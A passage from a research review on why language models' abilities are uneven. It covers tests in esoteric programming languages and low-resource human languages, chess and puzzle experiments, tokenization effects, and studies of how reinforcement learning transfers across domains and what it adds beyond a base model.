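Much of the final gain came from metaprogramming, in which the agent wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck code. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same. On one problem, it first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse routines that worked. JavaScript, another familiar language, worked almost as well. Opus solved 64 problems by generating Brainfuck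 from Python and 63 from JavaScript, but only 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly.

Weaker agents gained far less. Across the four languages, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, against 86.9% for Opus and 99.7% for GPT-5.4. The six agents were much closer on familiar work, all scoring between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real repairs to widely used Python projects. Written advice on the generator strategy didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. Sonnet solved 64 once it had a library of working helper code, most of it drawn from Opus's sessions. It evidently couldn't build such code itself, even with the advice. The EsoLang-Bench project page describes an earlier test in which OpenAI's Codex agent scored only 13.8% on Brainfuck, even with access to an interpreter.

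GPT-5.4 succeeded in an unfamiliar language without further training by turning the task into one that its training covered, a result that data coverage alone would not predict. Sharma and colleagues couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained it on esoteric languages, because they couldn't inspect its data. But such training couldn't explain why the same model solved 79 problems with a generator and 29 without one. Thin coverage of Brainfuck still limited what GPT-5.4 could write directly, but it could work around that limit by using Python, which its training covered densely.

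### The same questions in human languages

Human languages are a fairer test because none is hard for its native speakers the way Brainfuck is hard for programmers. The amount of text also varies enormously between languages. About 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for pretraining, are in English, and 0.0001% are in Fijian.

For its current models, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results on Global-MMLU, which asks the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the model's own score in English:

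| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% |

Anthropic's largest model in the comparison scores almost as well in Yoruba as in English, while its smallest scores 13% lower. The gap used to be much wider. In an older version of the page, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 reached 78.9% of its English score in Yoruba and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 46.1%. The older figures come from a different translation of the questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

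A model may answer questions in a language that it can't write well. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that open models given translated mathematics problems almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. When one of the models, Qwen3-235B, got a problem wrong in French, Russian or Thai, the cause was always a mathematical error and never a misunderstanding of the question. Models' scores on the translated problems had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on English mathematics, and almost none with users' ratings of the models. These correlations rest on only six model variants, but they fit the finding about English reasoning.

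Skorobogat and colleagues propose a test that requires a model to write in a language as well as understand it. The model translates an English passage into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English versions. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 on widely used languages and below 50 on languages with little text. Translators generally regard 80 as the minimum for a usable translation.

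In the broadest recent test of this kind, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), more than 50 models translated English sentences into 29 other languages and back. Translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of the web text in Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86. Each tenfold increase in text therefore went with a similar gain in quality, whether the language had little text or a lot. A language's share of the text accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in quality between languages (0.86² = 0.74).

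Successive releases have reduced models' disadvantage in languages with little text. Switching on a model's reasoning mode reliably improved translation but helped much less with grammar. Burkert and colleagues asked linguists to write sentences that test rules absent from English, such as Finnish vowel harmony, which requires the vowels of a suffix to match those of the word. Models had to decide whether each sentence was correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model reached 0.36, and models mostly erred by accepting incorrect sentences. A model that can discuss law in Finnish may miss a mistake that a Finnish child would notice, although these scores exaggerate the weakness because the linguists deliberately kept the sentences that current models found hardest.

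A language's share of the web is also only a proxy for how much of it a model saw in training. AI companies put extra work into languages with large markets, so Korean gets more attention than Czech despite having a smaller share of the web. A strong correlation across 29 languages therefore can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more effort. The language tests do rule out the simplest version of the difficulty objection, because Fijian is a language that ordinary people speak.

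The results for human languages resemble those for programming languages. In both, models do the work in a form they know well, English or Python, and convert the result. The gap between common and rare languages almost disappears on multiple-choice questions, because they need very little conversion, but remains wide for translation and for writing Brainfuck directly, which need the unfamiliar form throughout.

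### Chess as a deliberate addition

Developers can also fill a gap in training data on purpose. Karpathy said GPT-4 played better chess than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had put much more chess into its training data, and a paper from OpenAI partly supports this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by OpenAI's Collin Burns and colleagues, reports in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, written as lists of moves. OpenAI included only games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player, so it selected at least some of the chess deliberately. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or describe GPT-3.5's training data, so it can't confirm that the amount of chess increased or that an increase made GPT-4 play better.

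Tests from 2023 complicate the comparison between generations. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher had several OpenAI models play hundreds of games against chess programs. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text instead of chatting, played at a rating of about 1750, although 16% of its games included an illegal move. The chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less dependable. The instruct model could play well when it had to extend a list of moves, the form chess games take in training text. Post-training for conversation may have made the skill harder for the other models to use.

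A much smaller experiment shows that lists of moves are enough to teach a model chess. In *Chess-GPT's Internal World Model* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained a model with 50 million weights to predict the next character in records of 5 million games. The training data contained no rules or pictures of the board. The model reached a rating of about 1300, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. GPT-3 had 3,500 times as many weights, so general models of its generation were probably not too small to play reasonable chess.

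### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The causes of a commercial model's strengths and weaknesses are hard to trace because nobody outside the company knows what data it was trained on. Aatish Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* describes a language with 17 tokens: the 15 tiles, the empty square, and a full stop that means "solved". Each training sentence began with 16 tokens for the starting board, then listed the tiles to move, in order, and ended with the full stop.

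Bhatia drew a million starting boards at random and solved them with a conventional algorithm. The model was trained only to predict the next token of these solutions, written as sentences. On 3,000 new boards, it matched the algorithm's moves exactly on 2,996 and solved two more by another route. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards and the model had seen about one in ten million.

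Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its probabilities gave no sign of the errors.

Random boards are almost always thoroughly scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards probably included none. The boards people find easiest were therefore the rarest in the data, and the model's accuracy fell as the boards became easier.

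The training data did, in a sense, include the easy positions, since every training solution passed through a board one move from the end. But that position was only implied by a long list of earlier moves and was never written out as a starting board. The model learned a procedure that worked from almost any scrambled start but not from a nearly solved one. The tests of commercial models showed the same contrast between a common and a rare form of one task, but here the full training data is known, and the rare form should have been easier.

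The experiment used one small model and one puzzle, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in systems trained on trillions of tokens, which have seen easy and hard examples of most subjects. It does show that random sampling can leave a gap where a person would expect success, and that good average accuracy on new examples from the same source won't reveal it. A developer who knew about the gap could add easy boards to the training set. With general models, somebody first has to notice which simple cases are missing from the training data because nobody wrote them down.

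### Is every gap a gap in the data?

The machine-learning engineer Leandro von Werra takes the data-coverage account furthest, arguing in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that models do well on tasks they have trained on and are fragile elsewhere, with "no notable signs of generalization". On this view, models became good at programming because software developers leave a rich public record of their work. GitHub stores finished code along with its earlier versions and discussions of what was wrong with them. Von Werra counts over a billion changes and 500 million merged contributions a year. In his account, models then became good at mathematics once developers had collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data, some of it synthetic. Science lags behind because published papers describe results and leave out most of the failed experiments and arguments that led to them.

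Reinforcement learning is secondary in this account. It may be the most efficient way to produce an ability for the first time. After that, a developer can collect the model's successful answers and train other models to imitate them, which is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on the written reasoning of its reasoning model R1, and they acquired much of R1's skill without reinforcement learning of their own. Von Werra concludes that the remaining hard problems are those where data is sparse, private or impossible to verify.

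That last item makes the claim hard to test. If answers that pass a verifier count as data, then checkability is one more way of getting data, and any task that models fail can count as a data gap. It is more useful to ask what kind of data a skill needs, and in particular whether a model has to see something close to each problem it will solve.

Laura Ruis and colleagues investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a model's answer would change if a given training document had counted for more or less. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 5 million of the documents those models had trained on. For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For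 simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type. These documents usually showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or code, and seldom contained the answer.

Influence functions are approximations, and the study covers only easy mathematics and a small part of the pretraining text. But its findings are consistent with Bhatia's result that a model can solve boards it has never seen, and they explain why the frequency results are so much stronger for facts than for methods. A model needs separate documents for each fact but can use one set of worked examples for a whole class of problems. Von Werra's claim that models don't generalize is therefore too strong, and it is also hard to reconcile with new mathematical results, which no training text could have contained. Sharma and Chopra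 cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years.

The weaker claim that training data determines which procedures a model learns, and in which situations it can apply them, still holds. But a model can fail to learn material that is present in its training data, as Tsiokos (2026) found in a small experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* Tsiokos showed networks boards with four weights placed in five slots, and trained them to predict the type of the next board. Only the total in the first slot mattered for the prediction. A simple classifier that read the trained networks' internal states could recover that total 97% to 98% of the time, but the totals of the other slots only 5% to 10% of the time, even though all five slots were equally visible in the data.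 The networks mostly retained only the information that their training objective used. If larger models behave similarly, which Tsiokos leaves as an open question, counting documents will overestimate what a model has learned from them.

### Gaps caused by tokenization

Some failures come from how a model receives text, regardless of how much text it was trained on. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may hide the letters of a word or the place value of a digit. GPT-3.5's tokenizer cut long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 became 123, 456 and 7. People group digits from the right because that keeps the units, thousands and millions aligned. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse added commas to the numbers, so the model received 1, 234 and 567 instead. GPT-3.5's accuracy at adding long numbers rose by roughly 20 points, with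 no change to its training.

Here too, one problem was given in two forms, but one form worked better for a reason other than its frequency. The test doesn't fully rule out frequency, since numbers with commas may also appear more often beside careful arithmetic. Tokenization also can't explain every failure of this type. In Bhatia's puzzle, every tile has its own token, and the model still failed on easy boards. Sharma and Chopra checked that current tokenizers can represent a correct Whitespace program exactly. The models failed because they kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when the prompt forbade it.

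Reasoning can overcome some tokenization problems. DeepSeek-R1, for example, can spell out a word before counting its letters. This still depends partly on training data, because the model must have learned how the word's tokens are spelled, and it learns spellings from text in which people write words out letter by letter.

The tokenizer also depends on data. The usual method builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters that occur together most often in a sample of text. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words in a rare language break into many pieces. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Some of the correlation that Burkert and colleagues found between web share and translation quality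 may therefore come from worse tokenization, not only from fewer examples. If so, adding text in Fijian or Dzongkha without changing the tokenizer would close only part of the gap in translation quality.

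## Experiments that train on one subject and test on others

Training experiments change a model's training, whereas comparisons between common and rare tasks leave it as it is. Researchers give a model reinforcement learning on problems from a single domain, then test it in every domain alongside a copy without this extra training. These experiments measure whether practice in one domain, such as mathematics, also raises the score in another, such as law. Shu and Wei call this the coupling between capabilities.

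Repeating the procedure for several subjects produces a grid, with a row for each training subject and a column for each test subject. The diagonal shows how much practice in a subject helps in that same subject, and the other cells show transfer to other subjects. The trained copies differ only in their practice problems, so differences between the rows must come from those problems or from chance. But scores can change for reasons other than skill. For example, a model that learns to put its final answer where the grading program looks for it will do better on every test that uses that program.

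### Domains that gain from practice elsewhere

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on one domain at a time and tested them across six. Their problem collection, Guru, covers mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic problems include zebra puzzles, in which the model works out from a list of clues who lives where and who owns which pet. In the simulation problems, the model predicts the output of a short Python program, or works out what input it received, without running it. Fixed rules or software tests check the answers in every domain except science, where answers are more open-ended and a small language model compares them with a reference answer.

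For the grid, Cheng and colleagues drew 3,000 problems at random from each domain. They trained copies of the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Each copy trained on one domain, except for one that trained on all 18,000 problems. They used GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and continued each run until accuracy stopped rising.

Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model was trained on those domains. The larger model showed almost the same pattern, although its score on tables also rose modestly after training on other domains. The model trained on all the domains did about as well in each one as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. Both were trained on the same number of problems from that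 domain, so adding 15,000 problems from the others did not noticeably hurt performance.

The finished Guru-7B model, trained on the full collection of 92,000 problems, scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles. Three other models that started from the same Qwen2.5 base but trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. On HiTab, a test of questions about tables, Guru-7B scored 74.2% and the others between 50% and 55%. However, one of the three scored 87.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 77.3% for Guru-7B. The four models differ in the amount and kind of training as well as its range, so this comparison is much less controlled than the grid.

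Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science improve with practice in almost any subject because Qwen2.5 saw so much of them in pretraining. Reinforcement learning would then only have to bring out what the model already knows, and the coverage of the pretraining data would determine which skills benefit from training on other subjects. This is a hypothesis, because they did not vary the pretraining text, and difficulty could explain the same pattern. Within mathematics and code, the easier tests gained from practice in other subjects, while the harder ones gained much less. The tests with the lowest starting scores, which were in logic and simulation, gained almost nothing. Separating the two explanations would require pretraining two copies of a model, one with many logic puzzles in its text and one with none, and then giving both the same practice in mathematics.

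### Losses outside the trained domain

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*. They first compared 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and fact checking. On average, accuracy on a single attempt rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

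Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they were trained on, and six improved in other domains. Changes outside the trained domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. The developers used different starting models, data and settings, any of which could have affected the results.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment of their own. They started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and trained three copies with GRPO. One practiced on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 knowledge questions. The table gives accuracy on some of the benchmarks:

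| Benchmark | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 27.9% | 31.9% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
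| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

None of the three copies improved by a statistically significant amount outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues call mathematics and code structured because their solutions follow definite logical steps. They call knowledge questions unstructured because these depend on interpretation and background facts. Training on mathematics helped with code more than training on code helped with mathematics, and neither helped with knowledge questions. Training on knowledge questions raised the mathematics score but slightly lowered the score on knowledge benchmarks, even though rewards during training rose by 71%.

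Hu and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because unstructured reasoning includes the ingredients of structured reasoning, but not the reverse. To measure how similar the domains are, they also had one model solve sample problems and a second label each step of the solutions as planning, setting up, calculating, checking and so on. The mix of steps was most alike in mathematics and code, with a divergence of 0.18 on a scale where 0 means identical, and least alike in code and knowledge questions, at 0.69. This supports the simpler idea that skills carry over between tasks that require similar steps.

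The evidence for harm is weaker than the averages suggest, and "no transfer" describes the results in most of the knowledge subjects better than "damage" does. In all three runs, nearly all the loss on knowledge questions came from FinBench and MedQA. Law scores hardly changed, and PubMedQA scores rose every time.

The evidence that unstructured practice helps with mathematics is also weak. Among the released models, those trained on unstructured tasks gained an average of 21.4 points in mathematics, but most of that gain appears to come from one model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, which went from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024. The two models trained on finance got worse or stayed level on three of the four mathematics benchmarks. In the controlled experiment, the starting model had already learned much mathematical reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, so any practice at reasoning to a final answer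 might have made it more reliable, whether or not the practice problems required the skills used in mathematics.

### Transfer between puzzles, and to new problems of the same kind

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports that training carried over to other subjects much more readily. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs, each of which generates endless problems of one type and checks the answers. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve carrying out a procedure or a search, raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score to 45.6%, although the model improved little at the games.

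Thirteen of the 16 combinations tested showed a gain, and the three losses were small. Scores on ARC puzzles, which require working out the rule that transforms one colored grid into another, fell from 6.5% to about 4% after training on either algebra or games. In the Guru experiments, ARC scores also gained almost nothing from training on other subjects.

Every task in Reasoning Gym has an exact answer that a program can check. Nearly all of the tasks are structured by Hu and colleagues' definition, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found transfer between structured tasks, and only Hu and colleagues tested law and medicine.

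A more basic worry is that reinforcement learning might teach a model only about its practice problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, addressed it with a mathematical guarantee. Their reasoning is that if a change to a model takes few bits to write down, it can't contain the memorized answers to a large number of problems. The guaranteed accuracy on new problems is the measured accuracy minus a penalty, the main part of which is:

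√(C × ln 2 ÷ 2m)

Here C is the number of bits needed to describe the change in the weights, and m is the number of training problems. Ordinary training changes far too many weights for the formula to be useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a model normally, then trained a second copy to match it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Describing those numbers takes at most about 9,000 bits. With their 456,285 mathematics problems, the penalty is about 8 percentage points. With the 3,000 problems per domain of the Guru grid, it would be over 100 points, which would make the guarantee worthless.

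Using Qwen3.5-4B, they obtained guarantees in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, each 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. Practice therefore taught the model something that works on unseen problems, although part of it may have been how to present an answer. The guarantees cover only new problems from the same source as the training problems, so researchers still have to test the model in other domains to find out how it performs there.

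### Rewards compared with imitation

Training a model on one subject can produce narrow results with or without reinforcement learning. Training it to imitate worked solutions usually does more damage outside the practiced subject than reinforcement learning does. Huan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics in both ways. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that both versions got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, but the one trained with rewards lost less.

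Bai and colleagues tested those two models, and smaller ones trained by the same recipe, on five skills: calculating, listing all the possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors in a flawed solution. Reinforcement learning improved the five skills more evenly than imitation did. In the 4-billion-weight model, imitation roughly tripled the score for finding errors in mathematics but pushed listing and simulation below their starting levels. Both methods changed about 98% of the weights, by similar total amounts, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Imitating solutions with long chains of reasoning gave more even results than imitating short ones.

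In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the same starting models and mathematics data for both. Imitation cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 77.6% to 30.1%, but reinforcement learning only lowered it to 76.1%. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, imitation lowered the score from 86.9% to 79.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 90.7%. Across two starting models and five such tests, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised nine of the ten scores, typically by a few points.

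Shi and colleagues suggest an explanation: imitation forces a model to reproduce every token of someone else's solution, including its style, while a reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can keep most of its own habits. To check this, they used a sparse crosscoder, which breaks down the internal activity of related models into a shared list of features. Imitation added many features that the original model lacked and removed others. Reinforcement learning mostly kept the existing features and changed how strongly the model used them.

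They then looked for features behind the gains outside mathematics. For each of the five tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right, and found the features that were more active in the trained model. Only 50 features in one model and 16 in the other appeared in all five tests. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, and turning them up in the base models corrected 12% to 56%. These results fit the possibility that a reward carrying very little information can have broad effects by strengthening something the model uses in many subjects.

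The size of these effects is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues chose questions that the trained model always got right and the base model always got wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. A base model pushed into answering at random would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right. Some of the gains were well above that, and the features also had effects in the expected direction on two tests that Shi and colleagues had not used to find them.

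### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is probably about answer format. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. They used the base model and the "instruct" version, which Alibaba had already post-trained to follow instructions. The logic puzzles included knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth.

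| Practice | MATH500, base | MATH500, instruct | Zebra puzzles, base | Zebra puzzles, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 69.0% | 0.3% | 31.5% |
| Mathematics | 76.0% | 72.6% | 21.5% | 29.7% |
| Code | 50.8% | 72.0% | 31.2% | 32.1% |
| Knights and knaves | 68.4% | 73.2% | 30.7% | 17.9% |

Training on code raised the base model's score on zebra puzzles by 31 points, but it added less than a point to the instruct version's starting score of 31.5%. The base model's gain most likely came from learning to follow a request and present an answer, which the instruct version could already do, rather than from transfer between programming and logic.

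Formatting problems can also make a model seem to have lost ability. After training on code, the base model's score on MATH500 fell by almost 6 points, while the instruct version's rose by 3. Li and colleagues looked at the base model's answers and found that the rigid layout of the code problems had affected its answers to other questions, so the grading program often couldn't extract them. In another test, they trained the instruct version on knights-and-knaves puzzles with a prompt that asked for reasoning and an answer in separate labeled sections. It solved 73.2% of MATH500 with that prompt but only 1.8% with Qwen's usual prompt, so the low score didn't mean it had lost its mathematical ability.

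Similar effects appear in the other studies. Hu and colleagues tested released models, including a version of Qwen2.5 built for programming that solved 0.5% of the short programming problems in MBPP before reinforcement learning and 76.8% afterward. The first score almost certainly understates the model's ability, since it was built for programming. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as random guessing among five options, and 50.5% after practice in mathematics. The other started at 77.6% and didn't improve. Stojanovski and colleagues gave a small extra reward for proper formatting and attribute part of the early rise in rewards to it.

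Evaluation settings may matter as much as training. Hu and colleagues report 87.1% on MATH500 for the model copy they trained on mathematics, but 72.6% for a checkpoint saved after one pass through the training problems, in a longer run of what appears to be the same training. That difference is larger than any transfer between domains in their controlled experiment.

The starting model also affects how much training transfers to other subjects, and sometimes whether it helps or hurts them. When Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics training on a 3-billion-weight Llama model from Meta, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, whereas it had fallen by 1.8 with their earlier model. In both cases, mathematics gained about 5 points more than other subjects. Training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics problems raised the same Llama model's score on a standard mathematics benchmark by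 1.1 points, compared with 9.7 for a Qwen model of the same size. Results from Qwen models are hard to interpret, however, because these models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

Different tests explain another part of the disagreement. After training on mathematics, Li and colleagues' base model scored 21.5% on zebra puzzles, but the mathematics specialists in Cheng and colleagues' Guru comparison, built on the same base, scored 1% or less. Cheng and colleagues generated new puzzles with at least ten objects and five attributes, while Li and colleagues used an existing benchmark that includes much smaller ones. A model with modest skill at small puzzles could easily fail at large ones.

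Scores averaged over a broad domain can also be misleading. Knights-and-knaves puzzles and zebra puzzles both count as logic, but training the instruct version on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised its score on them from 10.1% to 99.1% and lowered its score on zebra puzzles from 31.5% to 17.9%. An average of the two would have shown a large gain in logic and hidden the decline on zebra puzzles.

The amount of transfer a study finds also depends on how long the model is trained. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between mathematics and the other domains widened during training and leveled off after about one epoch. When Li and colleagues trained the instruct version on another set of logic puzzles, its score on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, rose at first from 24.4% but then fell to 2.5% by the end. Studies that report the end of a long run will therefore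 find less transfer than studies that stop early or report the checkpoint with the best average score across all the tests, as Cheng and colleagues did for their grid.

The difficulty of the practice problems also mattered. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either an ordinary mixture of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The hard problems raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7%. But the model scored 73.1% on HumanEval, a test of simple programs, compared with 82.3% after the ordinary mixture. Its accuracy on simple programs had fallen sharply after about 100 steps. Concentrating on the hardest problems in one subject may therefore cause errors on easy tasks in another.

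Model size explains the least. The 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight models in the Guru grid behaved alike. Hu and colleagues found no clear trend between larger and smaller models of the same family, but they covered only four families, and in one of them the starting model differed between sizes.

### How far the results apply to leading models

These experiments used models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues note that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger, and acknowledge that nobody has shown their guarantees to be achievable at that scale. The training was also brief. Cheng and colleagues' longest runs took about three days on 160 graphics processors, while leading developers run reinforcement learning for far longer.

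The large swings in performance are the least likely to carry over to leading models. These models already follow instructions and format their answers before reinforcement learning on reasoning begins, so they have much less to gain from learning these skills. There is better support for the finding that training helps similar tasks more than distant ones, since several studies found this with different models, data and algorithms. It is uncertain, even for small models, whether performance on distant tasks gets worse or just improves less.

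Leading developers also train on many subjects together, which should limit the damage to any one of them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics and puzzles together cut the base model's average code score by 22.6 points. Adding code to the mixture prevented this drop and gave the best overall average of any combination, though it lowered puzzle scores somewhat. Cheng and colleagues likewise saw little interference between their six domains. But Hu and colleagues' mixture of mathematics, code and knowledge questions improved code by 1.9 points and lowered mathematics by 3.6. Even a successful mixture protects only the subjects in it, so subjects without a verifier, such as literary criticism, would have to rely on transfer. No experiment here measured transfer to such subjects.

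Longer training could instead widen the gap between mathematics and everything else. Hu and colleagues think the gap stopped widening after one epoch because the model was seeing the same 40,000 problems again. A developer with a steady supply of new problems would not reach that limit so soon.

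## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a trained model

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems it already solved sometimes. If most of the gain comes from reliability, reinforcement learning magnifies the unevenness left by pretraining, because it helps mainly where the base model already had some success. A score based on one attempt per problem rises whether the model solves new problems or becomes more reliable, so researchers also measure how many problems it can solve when given many attempts at each.

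### Success in one attempt and in many

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has three problems, and reinforcement learning changes a model's success rates as follows:

| Problem | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
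|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 99% | 23% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 17% | 32% | 66% | 41% |

The model's first answer is now right almost twice as often. But the whole gain comes from problem A, which the model was already certain to solve at least once in 256 attempts. The model has also nearly lost the ability to solve problem B. If its success rate on B had stayed at 2%, pass@1 would still have risen to 32% and pass@256 would have stayed at 66%.

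*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in several model families on mathematics, code and visual reasoning benchmarks. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small values of k, but their base models overtook them when k was large. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that on the mathematics benchmarks AIME 2024 and MATH500, only 0% to 1% of problems could be solved by the trained model but not by its base model, even with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues also examined how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have written them. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a model new ways of reasoning.

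When k is large, a model can raise its score by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is also little use to someone unless they can sample many times and have a verifier to pick it out. Yue and colleagues' result is about where an ability comes from, and a model that goes from 2% to 95% on a task is still far more useful.

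### Longer training, and a closer look at the gains

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which continued reinforcement learning for much longer. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the main finding of *ProRL* is that the trained model produced solutions that the base model did not.

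Yang's study includes a successor, ProRL v2, among 20 released models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Yang compared each with the reasoning model it started from, giving both the same token budget, which is the maximum length of an answer. An answer that runs past the budget counts as wrong. A model can therefore raise its score just by writing shorter solutions, and Yang divided each change in score into three parts to allow for this:

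- Finishing is the part that comes from answering within the budget.
- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often in the answers the model finishes.
- Reach is the part that comes from problems the starting model got wrong in all eight of its finished attempts, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

At budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the budget accounted for 82% of the change. On a set of problems where training had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems, so they had mainly been held back by the token limit.

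In all 16 cases where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers, reliability rose on physics problems. Reach never rose by more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of those apparent discoveries held up.

At the 8,000-token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain in physics came from finishing more answers within that limit. Yang tested only mathematics and physics, so longer training may still produce new solutions to other kinds of problems. The starting models had also been trained by distillation, which may have taught them new methods before reinforcement learning began. But on this evidence, the large gains that developers report for such models come mainly from finishing more answers and solving problems more reliably.

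### The Matthew effect

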